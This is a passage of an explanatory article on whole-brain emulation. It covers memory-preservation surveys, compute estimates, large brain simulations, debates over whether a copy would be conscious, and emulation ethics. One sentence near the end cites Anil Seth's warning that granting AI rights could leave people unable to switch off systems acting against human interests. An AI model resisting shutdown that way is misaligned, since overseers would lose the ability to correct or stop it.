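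A survey like this can show what a group believes and whether it agrees, but none of the respondents had a way to check whether a preserved brain contains a memory. Response rates were also low, so the people who answered may differ from those who did not. The invitation to neuroscientists mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have made it less likely to attract enthusiasts. The invitation to doctors named preservation after death in its title, so interest in the subject could have influenced who took part. Doctors also have no special knowledge of how synapses store memories, so their answers are more useful as evidence of what they would accept for patients.

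Gizmodo reports that all three surveyors work in cryonics, and Unpublished's *Doctors say there is a 25% chance a frozen brain or body* (2026) notes that a grant from CryoDAO, which funds cryopreservation research, supported the payments to doctors. The surveyors' interest in the subject is a reason to read the exact wording of the questions, which they published in full, before repeating a headline number, but it does not make the answers false.

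The survey's wording matters especially for brain copying. In the survey, 70.5% of neuroscientists agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in connections and synaptic strengths, not in molecular or subcellular details. Yet most said that reading out a memory would require measuring the types and locations of individual biomolecules, at least in some cases. Only 45.6% agreed that anyone could in principle read at least one specific memory from a static map of the whole brain that included its biomolecules, while 32.1% disagreed. An electron-microscope connectome contains far less than that map, so the survey's estimates of around 40% apply to what a well-preserved brain might hold, not to what today's scans would extract from it.

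## Computing power and the simulations of human size

A brain model with the correct parameter values still needs a computer that can hold it and run it at a useful speed. The size of that computer depends mostly on how much biological detail the model needs, which nobody yet knows. Supercomputers have already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but the wiring of those networks was generated from statistics and coarse scans.

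### The 2008 estimates

In their 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing resources needed to run a human brain in real time at different levels of detail. To estimate processing power, they multiplied the number of things the computer tracks by the number of arithmetic operations per update and the number of updates per second.

| Level of detail | Things to track | Memory (bytes) | Operations a second |
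|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 5 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ connections | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical state of every branch | 10¹⁶ variables | 10¹⁶ | 10²² |
| Concentrations of chemicals in cells | 10¹⁸ variables | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁵ |
| Proteins | 10¹⁹ variables | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁶ |
| States and locations of protein complexes | 10²¹ variables | 10²¹ | 10³⁰ |
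| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10⁴³ |

The range is so wide because all three numbers grow together. Compared with the spiking network, the molecular model has ten billion times as many things to track, updates them a trillion times as often and does a hundred times as much work in each update. (The factors listed for the spiking network actually multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the stated total, but an error of that size hardly matters here.)

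AI Impacts (2015), a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that the roadmap's workshop participants thought three levels of detail most plausible, with estimated requirements of 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ operations a second. Even that narrower range covers a factor of ten million. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain simulation run on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen with a theoretical peak of about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. LineShine could therefore meet the lowest estimate, but the middle one would require more than 3,000 such machines and the highest more than three million.

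Much of the increase in computing power needed to go from spiking neurons to electrical detail comes from the neuron model. The roadmap cites a 2004 comparison in which simulating one millisecond of a simple integrate-and-fire neuron takes 5 operations. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, which tracks the opening and closing of ion channels, takes 1,200. A detailed model may also split each neuron into thousands of compartments, each with its own equations. Some of this extra work may be unnecessary, since in the same comparison a model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich reproduced as many features of real firing as Hodgkin–Huxley did, with 13 operations per millisecond. But Izhikevich's model does not represent ion channels, so it could not show what happens when a drug or a neuromodulator changes them.

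### Why arithmetic is not the main limit

A simple model of the human neocortex shows where the difficulty lies. The neocortex has about 1.64 × 10¹⁴ synapses. Suppose each one takes up four bytes of memory, each neuron fires once a second, and each arriving spike costs ten operations per synapse. Then:

memory = 1.64 × 10¹⁴ × 4 bytes ≈ 0.66 petabytes

processing = 1.64 × 10¹⁴ × 1 × 10 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

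Updating the 16 billion neurons themselves, at 5 operations per millisecond each, adds about 5%. The total is far below the roadmap's figure because it includes a synapse's operations only when a spike arrives. Updating every synapse every millisecond would take 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

Zanichelli and colleagues list the American supercomputer El Capitan as having 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and a speed of 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The model would fill about 12% of that memory but use only 0.1% of the processing power. Four bytes (32 bits) per connection is enough to store the strength of a synapse, but identifying one target among 16 billion neurons takes 34 bits. The roadmap allows eight bytes per connection, which would double the memory needed to 1.3 petabytes, and synapses that learn would probably need more.

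Moving the data is harder than storing it. The model does ten operations for every four bytes it reads, or 2.5 per byte. One of LineShine's processors can do about 15 operations in the time its fastest memory takes to deliver one byte, so its arithmetic units would be idle at least five-sixths of the time. They would be idle for longer than that because each neuron's roughly 10,000 targets are scattered through memory, and computers fetch scattered data much more slowly than data stored together.

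The model also has to be spread over thousands of chips, so each spike has to reach many of them. The messages that carry spikes are very small. They averaged 357 bytes in the LineShine simulation, while the network works best with messages of several kilobytes. Feng and colleagues calculate that 357-byte messages would use only about 4.4% of a link's capacity. The chips must also stay synchronized, so in a simple design every chip waits for the slowest one before simulating the next millisecond.

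Better hardware has not closed this gap. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. Over a decade, that makes processing about 240 times faster, memory 10 times and connections 5 times. Neuromorphic chips avoid some of the problem by computing only when a spike arrives. The largest such system they describe, Intel's Hala Point, has 1.15 billion neurons but only 128 billion synapses, less than a thousandth of the number in the neocortex.

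### The cerebellum on the K computer

The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, and its regular structure makes a simulation of it easier to divide among processors. *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki, 2020) reports a simulation of 68 billion cerebellar neurons on all 82,944 nodes (separate computers) of the K computer, then Japan's leading supercomputer. Simulating one second of activity took 578 seconds.

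The team divided the cerebellum into tiles of one square millimetre, each with about 830,000 neurons. Most connections in the cerebellum are short, so each tile exchanged spikes only with its neighbours. That kept communication manageable as the model grew, but it would not work for the cerebral cortex, where many axons run to distant regions.

The computer drew the connections at random rather than copying them from a scan. The team set the probability of a connection for each pair of cell types, based largely on animal anatomy. For many types, the probability fell with distance along a bell-shaped curve. A Golgi cell, for example, had at most a 4% chance of connecting to any given granule cell.

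The team tested the model on a reflex that makes the eyes follow a slowly moving scene. The firing rate of its Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellum's cortex, rose and fell between 50 and 80 spikes a second, within the range that other researchers had recorded in rabbits, cats, monkeys and mice. At rest, however, the model's Golgi cells fired once every ten seconds, while those in rodents fire 2 to 25 times a second. The software also had no rule for plasticity, so the team could not test how the reflex adapts with practice, and such adaptation is one of the cerebellum's main functions.

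### The Digital Twin Brain

A group led from Fudan University in Shanghai went on to simulate a network with as many neurons as a whole human brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses running on 14,012 graphics processors. Simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds when neurons fired an average of 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), the group's entry for a supercomputing prize, gives the same speeds. The number of spikes more than quadrupled between the two cases but the running time less than doubled, so a large part of the time must be spent on work that does not depend on spikes, such as updating every neuron and synchronizing the processors.

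Memory determined how many neurons each processor could hold. Together the processors had about 224 terabytes of memory, or less than five bytes per synapse. The team gave each cortical neuron an average of 1,000 synapses, a tenth of the realistic number.

The wiring began with MRI scans of Jianfeng Feng, the paper's senior author.

1. The team divided the brain into about 24,000 voxels, each three millimetres wide, and gave each one a number of neurons proportional to its grey matter.
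2. Diffusion MRI, which detects the direction in which water moves along bundles of axons, supplied the probability of a connection between any two voxels. It cannot show which way signals travel along a bundle.
3. Inside each cortical voxel, the team arranged the neurons in layers according to a standard template, based partly on a map of a cat's visual cortex.
4. The computer then drew individual connections at random from these probabilities.

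The team adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the model's predicted blood-oxygen signal followed the one from Feng's functional MRI scans. At rest, the two signals had an average correlation of 0.93, but this was a limited test because the team had fitted the model to the same signal. A better test came from a task in which the subject rated pictures. The team fitted the model's input in one visual area and let activity spread from there. The correlation averaged 0.53 over the whole brain and 0.35 in the brainstem.

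These tests also reveal very little about single neurons. The team fitted a network of 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, and found that larger networks produced very similar signals. If a network 430 times smaller can match a brain scan about as well, the match is not evidence that the full-size network has the right connections.

### Why neither model is a copy of a brain

The cerebellum model does not represent any particular person. The Digital Twin Brain contains information about Feng only at the scale of whole voxels: the amount of grey matter in each, its likelihood of connecting to each of the others, and the typical synaptic strengths that made the model's predicted blood-oxygen signal match his. An average cortical voxel in the model holds more than 800,000 neurons, and the scan cannot show which of them are connected. Running the same procedure with different random numbers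 would produce a different set of synapses that fitted the scan equally well. If memories depend on particular synapses, neither model can contain anyone's memories.

Lu and colleagues list further omissions, including signal delays along axons, many receptors and ion channels, and changes in synaptic strength through learning. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, which announces a review of such models, argues that the main limit on copying an individual is how much of a living brain anyone can measure. In it, Feng, who also works at Warwick, says that current models reproduce only "selected structural and functional features".

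### What the Blue Brain Project showed

The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort that began in 2005, simulated far fewer neurons in much more detail. An early version simulated a column of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons. A later one covered 36 cubic millimetres and contained 14.2 billion synapses and 4.2 million neurons with realistic branches and ion channels.

No connectome of that tissue existed, so the project used a rule to generate one. Its software placed 60 types of cell at densities measured in real tissue and gave them branches cloned from real neurons. Wherever an axon passed close enough to a dendrite, the software marked a possible synapse, then removed most of these until the synapse density matched experimental measurements. The rule treats closeness as the main cause of connection, though real neurons may connect more selectively.

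Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model's spontaneous activity resembled that of living animals, and that the model reproduced the timing of responses to whisker movements. But the project had modelled a part of the cortex that does not specialise in whiskers, so some of the data used to check the model came from the wrong area. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac criticised the project for aiming at a brain "realistically connected in the statistical sense" instead of mapping one. Other critics point out that a model with the wrong settings can still produce realistic activity.

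The project had little choice, because nobody could map that much cortex at the time. Later mouse models used the methods it developed for combining scattered measurements. A network built by rule can also be a useful experiment. The Allen Institute built a model of mouse visual cortex from statistics, changed its wiring and compared each version with recordings. Some of the resulting predictions about real connections were correct.

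Both readings can be right, because they concern different goals. Wiring generated by rule can help researchers find out what a typical piece of cortex does and which features of its wiring matter. It can't replace a scan when the aim is to copy an individual, since the rule contains only what brains have in common. The particular arrangement of connections can matter a great deal, as the shuffled fly model showed.

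### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

Researchers still have to choose between size and detail. In November 2025, a team using Fugaku, the K computer's successor, reported a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex with 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. It used 145,728 nodes, or about 62 neurons per node. CerebroSim, which Feng and colleagues ran on LineShine in 2026, has 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes, or about 4.7 million neurons per node.

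| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | 27 processors | 50 days |
| Human cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 82,944 nodes | 578 seconds |
| Digital Twin Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 119 seconds |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | no figure |
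| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | no figure |

CerebroSim sustained 24.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, only about 1% of its nodes' theoretical peak. Most of its innovations concern moving and storing data. The software bundles spikes going the same way into larger messages. Because signals in a real brain take time to travel, a spike due to arrive 20 milliseconds later also doesn't have to be sent at once, so the computer can send it while doing other work. Together these changes made the simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it was with standard methods.

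CerebroSim can also run without storing its synapses, because its wiring is random within limits set by MRI and its synapses never change. A random-number generator that starts from the same seed always produces the same sequence, so the software can recreate a neuron's connections each time the neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the model, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. Izhikevich used the same idea in 2005 to run even more synapses on 27 processors. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it made his model unsuitable for emulation, and their objection still holds, because nobody can regenerate a real person's synapses from a seed, and the changes a synapse undergoes in learning have to be stored.

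The biological evidence for CerebroSim is weaker than the computing evidence. Feng and colleagues show the firing of 5,638 neurons in a normal and an epileptic version of the model and describe the differences, but they do not compare either version with recordings from people. They left out plasticity because they judged that biologists do not yet know enough to set its rules across a whole brain.

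LineShine could already store a scanned brain's wiring. It has about 13 petabytes of memory, and the roadmap's estimate for a human brain of spiking neurons is 8. If a copy also needed the electrical state of every branch, the memory estimate would rise only to 10 petabytes, but the processing required would rise ten-thousandfold, making arithmetic a serious limit too.

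## Whether a running copy would be intelligent, conscious and owed moral concern

If every earlier stage worked, a computer would be running a model of one person's brain with the right wiring and settings. Its intelligence would depend on what it could do, which people could test. It would be much harder to establish whether it was conscious, meaning that it had its own experiences, and the answer affects how people ought to treat it.

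### The emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the case for intelligence as an argument with three premises.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine.
3. An emulation of it would be an AI.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. If the premises are true, such an AI will exist unless something like a disaster or a decision not to build it prevents it.

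"Machine" here means only a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, as the parts of other organs appear to do. Someone who rejects the first premise must believe that something non-physical changes what the brain does. Chalmers is sympathetic to the view that consciousness is non-physical, but sees little evidence that anything non-physical changes the brain's behaviour. The second premise assumes that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as one likes. The third is close to true by definition, since an emulation reproduces the approximate pattern of a person's behaviour and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone.

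The argument supports human-level intelligence but nothing beyond it. Emulating a brain more accurately does not make it cleverer, so exceeding that level would take faster hardware, many copies working together or changes to the copy. The support for the second premise is also very theoretical. By the 2008 roadmap's estimate, simulating a brain molecule by molecule would take nearly four trillion trillion computers like LineShine. The argument is therefore useful to a real project only if a much coarser model is good enough.

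### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

One objection is that human thought does something no computer can do. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system (a fixed set of axioms and rules) covering enough arithmetic cannot prove every arithmetical truth. For any such system F, one can write a statement, G(F), that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F is consistent, G(F) is true and F cannot prove it.

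The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes how the philosopher J. R. Lucas applied Gödel's theorem to minds in 1961. Lucas argued that a person can see that the Gödel sentence G(F) is true for any computer proposed as a model of the mind, and so can do something that computer can't. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument and concluded that the brain must use quantum processes that no computer can reproduce.

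The usual reply is that a person can see that G(F) is true only by knowing that F is consistent. F can itself prove that G(F) is true if F is consistent, but it can't prove that it is consistent. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), Chalmers points out that a formal system capturing human reasoning might be as complicated as a brain, so there is no reason to think people could check its consistency either. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help, but F was meant to model one mind without those resources.

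Penrose also had a subtler argument, which Chalmers takes more seriously. Suppose I discover that my reasoning is equivalent to a formal system F. I trust my reasoning, so I conclude that F is sound and stays sound when I add the fact "I am F". I can then see that the Gödel statement of this larger system is true. But I am now equivalent to the larger system, which can't prove it. Penrose blames the contradiction on the assumption that I am a formal system.

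Chalmers blames the assumption that a reasoner knows for certain that it is consistent, because this assumption alone leads to a contradiction. Let G be the statement "I do not believe G". A reasoner who is certain of being consistent can work out that believing G would lead to a contradiction, so it concludes "I do not believe G". But that is G, so the reasoner now believes G and has contradicted itself. These steps don't require the reasoner to be a computer, so a mind that used uncomputable physics would have the same problem.

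*Provability of Consistency* (2026) challenges what the argument assumes about machines. It holds that the statement a system cannot prove is stronger than consistency requires, and that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency in a weaker sense.

Chalmers adds that even if Penrose were right, engineers might still achieve artificial intelligence by building a device that used the same quantum processes as the brain. The plan to run a scanned brain as a program on an ordinary computer would still fail, but the Gödel argument gives little reason to think Penrose is right.

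*Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully* (Highfield, 2026) raises a more practical doubt about whether digital computers can reproduce what an analogue brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard already allows for inexact reproduction, since it requires only that a model's errors stay below the brain's own noise.

### Levels of detail and the need for a body

Choosing how much detail to model is a more serious difficulty. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that evolution has made the brain's signalling hard to separate from the upkeep of its cells. Nitric oxide, a gas that neurons use as a signal, passes through membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it in an impractical number of places. Some spikes appear to protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging chemicals. If such effects matter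 everywhere, there is no level below which a modeller can safely ignore detail.

For a program, though, each of these is another quantity to calculate, such as the concentration of a gas at each point. Adding them would move a project towards the roadmap's more computationally demanding models, which are not yet feasible but not impossible in principle. Seth accepts that computers can simulate any mechanism at least approximately. He says a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may be real intelligence, because intelligence concerns what a system does, although some biological forms of it might never be possible to simulate.

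Seth describes new methods that could narrow this disagreement by testing whether knowing a system's fine details improves predictions beyond what its large-scale state allows. For now, Jeffrey Brown, who studies brain wiring at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists have no consensus on what "good enough" means.

A copied brain would also need something to sense and act on. People who are paralysed from the neck down remain fully intelligent, so a copy could probably manage without most movement. But their brains still receive hormones, sugar and signals from their organs. Zanichelli and colleagues include hormones and other body-wide signals among the inputs an emulation may need. A virtual body would only have to reproduce the signals that reach the brain, not every liver cell. Getting those signals wrong could still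 do a lot of harm, since in living people a badly abnormal level of thyroid hormone or cortisol can cause confusion, depression or psychosis.

### What a successful copy would have to do

Matching a brain at rest proves very little. The Digital Twin Brain followed its subject's resting scans closely despite its random wiring.

A copy with fixed synapses might still hold a short conversation, because the brain keeps some information in mind through continuing neural activity. But it would forget each new fact soon after its attention moved on. It also could not learn physical skills, which people with severe amnesia often can. It might pass for a person for a few minutes, but it could never learn a job, so it would not be generally intelligent.

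Zanichelli and colleagues grade models by how long their learning lasts, from seconds to years, and by whether they can handle situations unlike those used to build them. The table lists a possible series of tests, starting with the least demanding.

| Test | What researchers would do | What a model could lack and still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Resting activity | compare its rhythms and firing with recordings | correct wiring, memories, learning |
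| Prediction | give it past activity and check what it predicts next | correct internal causes |
| Perturbation | stimulate or silence the same cells in the model and the animal | lasting changes from experience |
| Behaviour in a body | compare it with the animal, then put a scrambled brain in the same body | learning, individual memories |
| New learning | teach both the same unfamiliar task, and compare their mistakes and what they retain days later | individual memories |
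| Old memories | look for something that only this individual had learned | memories and abilities not tested |

Researchers could run a clear version of the last test on animals. One team would train some mice to turn left at a signal and others to turn right, then preserve their brains. A second team would scan and run the brains without knowing which mouse had learned which turn. If the copies turned the way the original mice were trained to turn much more often than chance, the memory must have survived every stage.

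A human copy would be harder to check, because scanning destroys the original. A volunteer could take psychological tests and leave a sealed record of private memories before the scan. Researchers could still disturb the copy and compare its responses with typical human responses. For example, a simulated anaesthetic should make the copy stop responding at a realistic concentration. No copy of any animal's brain has yet passed the learning or memory tests.

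### Replacing neurons one at a time

A copy that passed every test would be intelligent by Chalmers's definition, even if it felt nothing. Whether it would feel anything depends partly on whether functionalism is true. Functionalism is the view that a mind depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, defends a version of this view with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with artificial parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour therefore never changes. By the end, the whole brain is artificial, and the person's consciousness has either vanished suddenly, faded gradually or remained throughout.

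Suppose the parts of a person's brain were replaced one by one. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny part would turn a fully conscious person into one with no experience, which seems very unlikely. If it faded, the person would at some point have only dim or partial experiences while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a working mind could be so wrong about itself, and concludes that consciousness would remain. On this view, any system with the same causal organisation has the same experiences.

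The philosopher Ned Block objects that this argument assumes what it sets out to prove. If consciousness depends on biological material, it would change as the material changed, and a person can fail to notice a change in experience. Others, including Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, doubt that silicon parts could match living neurons exactly. If the parts couldn't, behaviour would change as well, and the puzzle would not arise. Seth agrees, and thinks imagining a perfect replacement tells us little if nobody could make one.

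These criticisms weaken the argument but give no reason to think that an accurate copy would be unconscious. A more important limitation for brain copying is that the thought experiment uses perfect parts, while a scanned brain would be an approximation. The argument is strongest for copies that have passed demanding perturbation tests, and much weaker for a model that only produces convincing conversation.

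### Simulated storms

John Searle's best-known objection is that a simulation of a process differs from the process itself. Shayne Heffernan's *Our Consciousness Is Linked to Our Humanity, and AI Should Extend It* quotes his 1980 remark that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to "leave us all drenched". Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind argued similarly in 2026, and *Un article de Google DeepMind soutient que les LLM ne seront jamais* illustrates his argument with a graphics chip that could simulate photosynthesis perfectly without making any glucose. Lerchner also argues that a computer's symbols have meaning only because a conscious person has decided what they stand for. InfoCom's *Η Google DeepMind απορρίπτει την πιθανότητα συνείδησης στην ΤΝ* (2026) reports that outside academics pointed out that others had been making such arguments for decades.

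Chalmers replies that some properties survive simulation, since a simulated computer really computes even though a simulated storm isn't wet. The storm comparison cannot settle whether consciousness is more like wetness or computing, because that is the point in dispute.

Searle also imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, a 2025 paper, lists the main replies, including that the whole system understands Chinese and that a program reproducing the brain's causal structure would be a different case. Searle answered the second reply by imagining a person who opens and closes water valves in the pattern of a Chinese speaker's synapses, and said that neither the person nor the pipes would understand Chinese. But no single neuron understands Chinese either, so the example leaves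 open whether the whole system might.

### Integrated information theory

Another objection is that a computer running the copy may have the wrong hardware for consciousness. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, holds that consciousness depends on Φ (phi), a measure of how strongly a system's physical parts constrain one another's past and future states as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Under this theory, a computer's Φ depends on the physical wiring of its chips, whatever program they run. An ordinary processor has very little Φ because each component directly affects only a few others. In 2015 Tononi and Christof Koch argued that even a perfect simulation of a human brain on such a computer would therefore have almost no experience. The theory allows that hardware with physical connections like a brain's might be conscious.

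The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a large, simple grid of logic gates could have more Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted this consequence, but many people regard it as a reason to reject integrated information theory. Heffernan describes a test on 256 people, published in 2025, in which brain activity matched some of the theory's predictions and some of its main rival's, but the results seriously challenged both. The experiment studied human brains, so it bears only indirectly on computers.

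If the theory is right, a copy could describe its pains and pleasures just as the original would while feeling almost nothing. Moving the same program to different hardware could then make it conscious without changing what it says.

### Consciousness and life

Seth's own proposal, biological naturalism, is that only living things can be conscious. He starts from the theory that brains perceive by predicting their sensory signals and correcting the errors. The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, mainly to regulate things like blood pressure, and Seth thinks emotions feel good or bad because they are part of this regulation. Every cell also keeps itself alive by constantly rebuilding its own parts, which computers don't do. Seth therefore thinks experience may depend on a body that has to keep itself alive.

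A good emulation could reproduce much of this, including the predictions, the errors and the signals from a virtual body. Seth would answer that simulated metabolism is still not metabolism. The remaining evidence that consciousness requires life is that everything known to be conscious is alive. This is weak, because everything known to be conscious also has a brain, and until recently everything that could hold a conversation was alive. Chalmers adds that nobody can explain how neurons produce experience either, so the mystery is no greater for silicon. Seth says his arguments make the computational view less plausible but do not disprove it.

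Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter. Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) was one of 19 people who wrote a 2023 assessment that found "no obvious technological barriers" to conscious AI on many mainstream theories. Seth notes that the assessment started from the assumption that the right computations are enough for consciousness. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, cited in *AI and Consciousness*, 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100.

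A brain copy's claim to be conscious would be better evidence of consciousness than a chatbot's. Language models learn from human writing about consciousness, so they can claim to have feelings just because people do. An accurate copy would make the claim through the same causal process as the original person. Someone who thinks this process has to occur in living cells, or in the right kind of chip, could still doubt the copy.

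### Whether the copy would be the same person

Even a conscious copy might not be the person who died. Chalmers imagines that technicians scan a man called Dave without harming him and start a digital version. It seems natural that the living man is still Dave, with Dave's property and friends, and that the digital version is a copy. If so, destroying the original brain during the scan shouldn't turn the copy into Dave.

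The opposite argument is that if a person survives having 1% of their brain replaced with artificial parts each month, they apparently survive the whole process after 100 months. They should also survive if it takes hours or seconds, and it is hard to see why replacing the whole brain at once would be different. Chalmers leans towards thinking that a person could survive destructive copying, but would hesitate to try it.

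Other philosophers are just as divided. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and rebuilt it from new matter, while 31% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person would die. Whether the person survives is the most important question for someone hoping to live on, but it doesn't affect whether the copy would be intelligent or able to suffer.

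### Faulty, paused and duplicated minds

Suffering becomes a practical issue well before anyone copies a human, because projects will start with animals. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, proposed that researchers assume an emulation could have any mental property of the original and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would get the protections of a laboratory mouse. It could also get better pain relief, since researchers could block pain in software without a drug's side effects. Jonathan Birch's book *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) also treats animal emulation as one way sentient software might arise.

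Flies may fall under Sandberg's rule too. Heffernan quotes a 2024 declaration by scientists and philosophers that there is "at least a realistic possibility" of consciousness in many invertebrates. Current fly models leave out so much, including lasting memory and most chemical signalling, that there is little reason to worry about them, but the concern would grow as they improved. Researchers hope to test treatments on emulated brains instead of live animals, but a model that reproduced a mouse's response to pain accurately enough to replace the animal would also be the most likely to feel pain.

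The first human copies would probably be faulty. A wrong value for one receptor might leave a copy in constant pain, panic or delirium, perhaps unable to report it. Engineers normally fix a program by running it, finding the error and running it again, but each failed run of a copy might involve suffering. Testing separate circuits first would reduce the risk. So would shutting a copy down automatically when its activity resembled severe distress, although that depends on knowing what distress looks like in a damaged brain.

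Pausing a copy is different from killing it, because a saved copy can resume from the same moment. It feels nothing while paused, but it could lose decades with its family or wake up as someone else's property. Deleting the last saved version would be much closer to killing it.

Running many copies would multiply the moral stakes. A thousand copies running at ten times normal speed would together live through about 190 years in a week. If they all received the same inputs, they would have identical experiences, and philosophers disagree about whether that would mean a thousand sufferers or one. Nick Bostrom argued in 2006 that duplicating a brain duplicates its experience. Seth, in *The illusion of conscious AI*, warns that conscious machines could create new suffering "at the click of a mouse".

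Too much caution would also do harm. In Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth warns that if people gave AI systems rights, they might be unable to switch off even systems that acted against human interests. Sandberg's rule could hold back useful research for the sake of programs that feel nothing. The burden is small if the rule requires simple precautions such as blocking pain, and much larger if it gives every saved copy a right to run.

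A volunteer could consent before death to particular experiments, and every copy would remember consenting. But any copy might later change its mind, and the volunteer's earlier consent would be a poor reason to make it continue.

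## Whether copying a brain would explain general intelligence

The 2008 roadmap claims that a project can copy a brain without understanding it as a whole. If so, a working copy might be generally intelligent without anyone knowing why. Someone running a copy of a chess champion's brain, for example, could show it a position and see what the champion would play, without learning how the champion found the move.

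Someone with a working copy of a champion player's brain could predict the player's moves by running it. But to explain the player's skill, they would also need a description, short enough for a person to follow, of why the copy works and what would happen if parts of it were different. For general intelligence, that description would have to cover what lets a brain learn tasks unlike any it has met, and which features it could lose and still learn them.

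### A chip with a perfect wiring diagram

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether a complete wiring diagram and unlimited recordings would be enough to explain how a system works. They used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Another team had already removed the chip's casing with chemicals, photographed the silicon through a light microscope and traced how all 3,510 transistors connect. A simulation based on this map was accurate enough to run the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

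Engineers know how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, performs an operation such as addition on numbers in small stores called registers, saves the result and moves on to the next instruction. Jonas and Kording could therefore check whether the standard methods of neuroscience led to this description. The table includes one result from an earlier study of the same chip.

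| Method | Finding | Why it did not explain the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | several "types" of transistor | the chip has only one physical type |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | some transistors that only one game needed | they do general jobs, such as adding digits |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the screen | some that seemed tuned to brightness | none had a direct role in setting the brightness |
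| Averaging activity over regions | rhythms resembling brain waves | the rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing which regions' activity predicts that of others | some real influences | the method missed others |
| Reducing all the activity to a few patterns | the chip's clock and its read–write signal | both are real, but reveal little about how it computes |

Disabling individual transistors is the test most like a common experiment on brains. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 had no effect. The remaining 385 each mattered to only one or two games, so a careless researcher might have concluded that a transistor was responsible for Donkey Kong in particular. But Donkey Kong differs from Space Invaders because of the program on the cartridge, which is not part of the chip.

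In that respect the chip was an unfair test, because a brain keeps much of what it knows in its own wiring. Jonas and Kording also recorded only the start of each game, and they think the method would have worked better if the chip had repeated a single operation. In other respects the chip was much easier to study than a brain. Its parts are all of one type, it has no randomness, and they could record and change everything. They had a mechanism and could predict its behaviour perfectly, yet their analysis did not produce the explanation that engineering students learn in a term. Jonas and Kording do not conclude that connectomes are useless, since they could not have simulated the chip without its wiring diagram.

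### Short rules and long lists of weights

Artificial neural networks are a closer comparison, because they learn. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network has millions of weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Students can learn to understand the code, but nobody can tell from reading the weights how the network recognises a cat.

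Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difference to compression. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well. Attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, had stalled at around 100,000 adjustable numbers, still far too many for a person to follow. They argue that this is because the world is full of detail. People know roughly 30,000 categories of object, and many facts about them. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song describes them as red, and no short formula generates such facts.

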